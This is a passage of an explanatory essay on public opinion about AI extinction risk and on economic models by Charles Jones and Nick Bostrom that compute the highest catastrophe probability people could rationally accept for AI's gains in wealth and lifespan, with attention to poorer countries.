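The Collective Intelligence Project, which gathers public views on AI, covers far more countries. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports on seven rounds of online discussion held that year with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. Fifty-three percent expected AI to improve their community's wellbeing, and 23 percent expected AI to worsen it. Fifty-five percent trusted chatbots, but only about 34 percent trusted AI companies, so someone who enjoys using a chatbot may still not want its developer to make decisions about human survival.

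The opinions people gave in these discussions don't show how their views changed once they knew more. The samples are also small in each country. A later round averaged 16 participants per country (1,103 people in 69 countries), and the Collective Intelligence Project says it isn't a nationally representative poll.

### When extinction is the subject

A study at Harvard University did ask about extinction directly. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people before and after a talk and two-sided conversation about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares co-wrote. They asked how likely unimpeded AI development was to cause extinction or severe disempowerment, how confident people were in that estimate, and how high a global priority the problem should be. Only 89 people completed both surveys, and all of them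 had chosen to attend an event about this risk, so even a large change in their estimates would be weak evidence about the public in a city such as Lagos. People's estimates of the risk also don't show whether they would choose to take it.

Many American voters who think AI is likely to cause human extinction do not rank it among their top issues. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two top issues. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 25 percent of all voters believed extinction was likely and did not rank AI as a top issue, which is more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

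People can care about AI risk without making it a priority. A voter may worry more about this month's rent, or think that no politician can do anything about AI. But if Americans can believe that AI is likely to kill everyone without making it a priority, informing a farmer in Bihar about the risk might change her beliefs without making her demand a halt. Not demanding one wouldn't mean that she accepted the risk.

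### Estimating informed opinion without informing anyone

A cheaper method is the statistical one behind the British estimate of informed support for staying in the European Union. In the 1990s, the political scientist Larry Bartels used an earlier version to study American presidential elections. He estimated that sitting presidents and their parties' candidates did about five percentage points better, on average, than they would have with fully informed voters. Scott Althaus later applied the approach to opinions on policy.

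Bartels's version lets the effect of knowledge vary between groups. For example, learning about AI might make a farmer more enthusiastic about it and an office worker more anxious. This is more realistic than assuming one effect for everyone, but it makes the shortage of informed people in poor rural areas a more serious problem, because estimating the effects requires informed people in every group.

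Bartels's version also doesn't solve the problem that worried people may be likelier to read about AI catastrophe, and the resulting error could be large. Imagine a town of 1,000 people, of whom 200 are anxious by temperament and 800 are relaxed. Eighty percent of the anxious and 20 percent of the relaxed object to advanced AI, so 320 people object in all. Now suppose that 100 people from each group have read about catastrophe risk, and that reading about it changed nobody's mind. Among the readers, the share who object is

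$$\frac{100 \times 80\% + 100 \times 20\%}{200} = 50\%.$$

Opposition among everyone else is 27.5 percent. A researcher who couldn't measure temperament would conclude that informing the whole town would raise opposition from 32 to 50 percent, when it would actually have no effect.

The method could just as easily err the other way. In Pew's South Korean data, people who had heard a lot about AI were about twice as likely to be mainly excited as those who had heard a little. Researchers would probably predict that informed Koreans would be more enthusiastic if they counted general familiarity with AI as knowledge, but might predict less enthusiasm if they counted knowledge of catastrophe risk.

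An experiment could avoid the problem by telling a random half of a national sample about the executives' estimates, the experts who dismiss them and the possible benefits. The halves would be alike in temperament, so a difference between their answers would come from the information.

### A formula for the break-even risk

The Stanford economist Charles Jones offers a way to think about how much risk a person with all this information could reasonably accept. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he weighs faster economic growth against a chance of extinction, using standard economic assumptions about wellbeing. His models give the break-even risk, which is the highest probability of catastrophe a person would accept in exchange for the benefits.

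The simplest version needs two numbers. The first, $G$, is the factor by which AI multiplies a person's consumption if everything goes well, so $G = 2$ means she can buy twice as much. The second, $u$, is the value of a year of her life divided by a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones values a year of life at around $250,000, based on a value of about $10 million for the remaining 40 years of a 40-year-old's life. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so $u$ is roughly 6.

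Jones first considers log utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Going from $4,000 to $8,000 a year helps a person as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. Let $U(c)$ be her wellbeing in a year at consumption $c$, with death counted as zero, and let $U'(c)$ be the extra wellbeing per unit of additional consumption. Economists convert a year of life into years of consumption by dividing $U(c)$ by $c\,U'(c)$. With log utility, $U'(c) = 1/c$, so the divisor is 1 and the value of a year of life, in years of consumption, equals her wellbeing that year, $u$.

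If she refuses the gamble, she gets $u$ each year. If she accepts, she has a probability $\delta$ of dying and getting nothing, and a probability $1 - \delta$ of surviving with $u + \ln G$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The two options are equally good when

$$(1 - \delta)(u + \ln G) = u.$$

Solving for $\delta$ gives the break-even risk:

$$\delta^* = \frac{\ln G}{u + \ln G}.$$

The number of years she expects to live cancels out, because it is the same with either choice. For an average American whose consumption would double,

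$$\delta^* = \frac{0.693}{6 + 0.693} \approx 10\%.$$

A woman with the same preferences who lives on a tenth as much, $4,000 a year, has a $u$ that is lower by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, or about 3.7. If her consumption also doubled, her break-even risk would be about 16 percent. She would give up less money to protect her life because she has less money, not because her life is worth less, and doubling a small income is still a large improvement.

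| Consumption if AI goes well | Break-even risk at $40,000 a year | Break-even risk at $4,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% higher | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 50% higher | 6.3% | 9.9% |
| Twice as high | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| Ten times as high | 27.7% | 38.4% |

The same formula gives the increase in consumption someone would need to accept a particular risk. At Dario Amodei's estimate of 25 percent, the American's consumption would have to rise more than sevenfold, and the poorer woman's nearly three and a half times. At Sundar Pichai's 10 percent, the American's would have to almost double, and the poorer woman's would have to rise by about 50 percent.

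### Who receives the gains

Jones expects people on low incomes to be more willing to gamble for a much higher standard of living. That fits the optimism in many poorer countries, but the argument depends on those gains reaching the people who live there. If American consumption doubled while the poorer woman's rose by only 10 percent, her break-even risk would be 2.5 percent, a quarter of the American's. If AI took her job and left her worse off, she shouldn't accept any risk.

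Uncertainty about the gains also lowers the figure. If her consumption had only a one-in-four chance of doubling and otherwise stayed the same, she would break even at about 4.5 percent. Someone who tells a pollster that AI will make her more productive may be right, but she may be mistaken about who will get the profits.

A 53 percent increase in income, or about $2,100 a year, would make the gamble as acceptable to her as to the American by raising her break-even risk to 10 percent. The American needs an extra $40,000 to reach the same level. Developers who want the support of people in poorer countries could therefore improve the deal fairly cheaply, at least in theory, by guaranteeing them a share of the gains.

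Gains from ordinary growth or from existing AI shouldn't count towards $G$, since she could have those without the gamble.

Jones also considers AI that runs for years, raising consumption by 10 percent a year and carrying the same risk of extinction each year. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as the yearly risk multiplied by $u$ is less than the growth rate. At a risk of 1 percent a year, the average American with log utility should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer at a total extinction risk of about one in three. At 2 percent a year, the same person should switch it off at once, because $2\% \times 6 = 12\%$, which is more than 10 percent.

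The poorer woman would start by multiplying 2 percent by 3.7, which gives only 7.4 percent. She should keep the AI running for about 13 years, until she is 3.7 times richer, at a total risk of 23 percent. So two people with the same facts and preferences could reasonably disagree about whether to start. Jones calls the 1 and 2 percent figures "completely made up", but they show how much the answer depends on a risk that nobody can measure precisely.

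### Richer, but only up to a point

Log utility makes very large fortunes attractive, because each doubling of consumption adds as much wellbeing as the last. Many economists think extra consumption loses its value faster than that. They describe how fast with a number called $\gamma$, which is 1 for log utility and higher when the value falls faster. At $\gamma = 2$, each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, and no amount of money can raise a person's wellbeing above a fixed ceiling.

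For the average American, $\gamma = 2$ lowers the break-even risk for a doubling of consumption from 10 to about 8 percent. Infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain death under log utility, but a risk of at most one in seven with $\gamma = 2$. That limit halves to about 7 percent when Jones accounts for the 2 percent a year by which people would ordinarily get richer without AI.

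This correction doesn't carry over easily to poor countries. At $\gamma = 2$, fitting the formula to American data makes wellbeing at consumption $c$ equal to $7 - 1/c$, where $c$ is 1 for the average American. At a tenth of American consumption, this gives $7 - 10 = -3$, which would mean that the woman on $4,000 a year would be better off dead. Billions of people live on that much or less and plainly value their lives. So researchers can't use the American curve to decide what risk a villager in Nigeria should accept, and would need to know how Nigerians themselves trade money against danger.

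### Longer lives and descendants

AI might also help people live longer, which can matter more than making them rich, because extra money is worth less to people the more they have, while extra years of life are the same kind of good that the gamble puts at risk. Jones gives the following break-even risks for a society that adds up everyone's wellbeing and gives less weight to the future. "Longer lives" means a life expectancy of 200 years instead of 100.

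| Value of $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At $\gamma = 2$ or 3, doubling people's lifespans raises the acceptable risk far more than making them infinitely rich does. Someone who values all her years equally would break even at a risk of about 9 percent if AI gave her 10 percent more of them, even with no increase in income. For people in poor countries, better medicine could therefore be a stronger reason to accept AI than higher wages, provided they couldn't get the medicine more safely some other way.

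Concern for descendants usually pushes in the other direction. If a mother expects her living children to gain and lose in the same proportions as she does, including them doesn't change her break-even risk. But she may also want humanity to continue after she has gone. Suppose she gives this as much weight as her own life, and that AI wouldn't otherwise affect it. Then $u$ counts twice in the formula, and the average American's break-even risk for a doubling of consumption falls from 10 to about 5.5 percent:

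$$\frac{0.693}{6 + 6 + 0.693} \approx 5.5\%.$$

Jones finds something similar by giving the future more weight. With infinite consumption and $\gamma = 2$, the acceptable risk falls from 7 to 3 percent. If AI also doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because many future people would enjoy the extra years. Part of this increase comes from the population growing faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting of the future, Jones gets 50 percent. Someone can want her grandchildren to exist without thinking that a larger population is better, so she could reject both figures.

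In the models, a 10 percent chance of extinction is also no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, a view that would lower the acceptable risk.

### Bostrom's argument from ordinary death

The philosopher Nick Bostrom reaches much higher numbers by concentrating on lifespan. Bostrom starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone alive will eventually join them unless medicine improves enormously. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, people could keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to build it, superintelligence increases life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction, $x$, satisfies

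$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40,$$

which means that $x$ can be as high as 97 percent.

This shows that people who are going to die anyway can have a reason to accept a high risk. But it values the year 3400 as much as next year, and few people think that way. Bostrom's own models also include an annual discount of 3 percent on future years. With that discount, the 40 years are worth about 18 years of life now and the 1,400 years about 33, so the break-even risk falls to

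$$1 - \frac{18.2}{32.6} \approx 44\%.$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years of life instead of more than a thousand, the figure would be 33 percent without discounting and about 15 percent with discounting. Bostrom also allows for people who value extra years less when they already have many. He points out that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately.

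People who would accept a high risk rather than never have superintelligence may still prefer to wait for it, just as someone who would agree to dangerous surgery may wait for a better surgeon. In Bostrom's basic timing model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research cuts it by a fifth each year, the best time to launch is after about three years, when the risk is just under 10 percent.

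That wait is probably too short, because the model gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year. The actual worldwide rate is about one in 140, since most people are fairly young and most deaths come late in life. If the model used that rate and held it constant, the best wait would lengthen to nearly nine years, by which time the risk would be about 3 percent. Waiting would still lead to deaths, particularly among people who are already old.

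People of different ages therefore have different interests. If AI offered 20 extra years, someone with 10 years left would break even at a risk of 67 percent, and someone with 60 years left at 25 percent. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, since they have less to lose or less time to wait. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom notes that their people still have fewer years left on average.

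Bostrom doesn't claim that they would all say so in a survey. An old man may prefer to wait for the sake of a grandchild, and people in different countries may disagree about how dangerous AI is. Sick people may also be more attached to the life they have than outsiders expect. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The patients weren't choosing about AI, but their answers are a reason not to assume that people in bad circumstances will gamble freely.

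Bostrom also leaves aside which countries would benefit most, and for poor people that could decide the matter. Suppose the treatment existed but a woman in rural Niger had only a 1 percent chance of getting it. Her life expectancy if AI went well would be

$$0.01 \times 1400 + 0.99 \times 40 = 53.6 \text{ years},$$

and the highest risk that would still lengthen her expected life would fall from 97 to about 25 percent, before any discount for the distant future. With no chance of getting the treatment, and no other benefit from AI, it would be zero.
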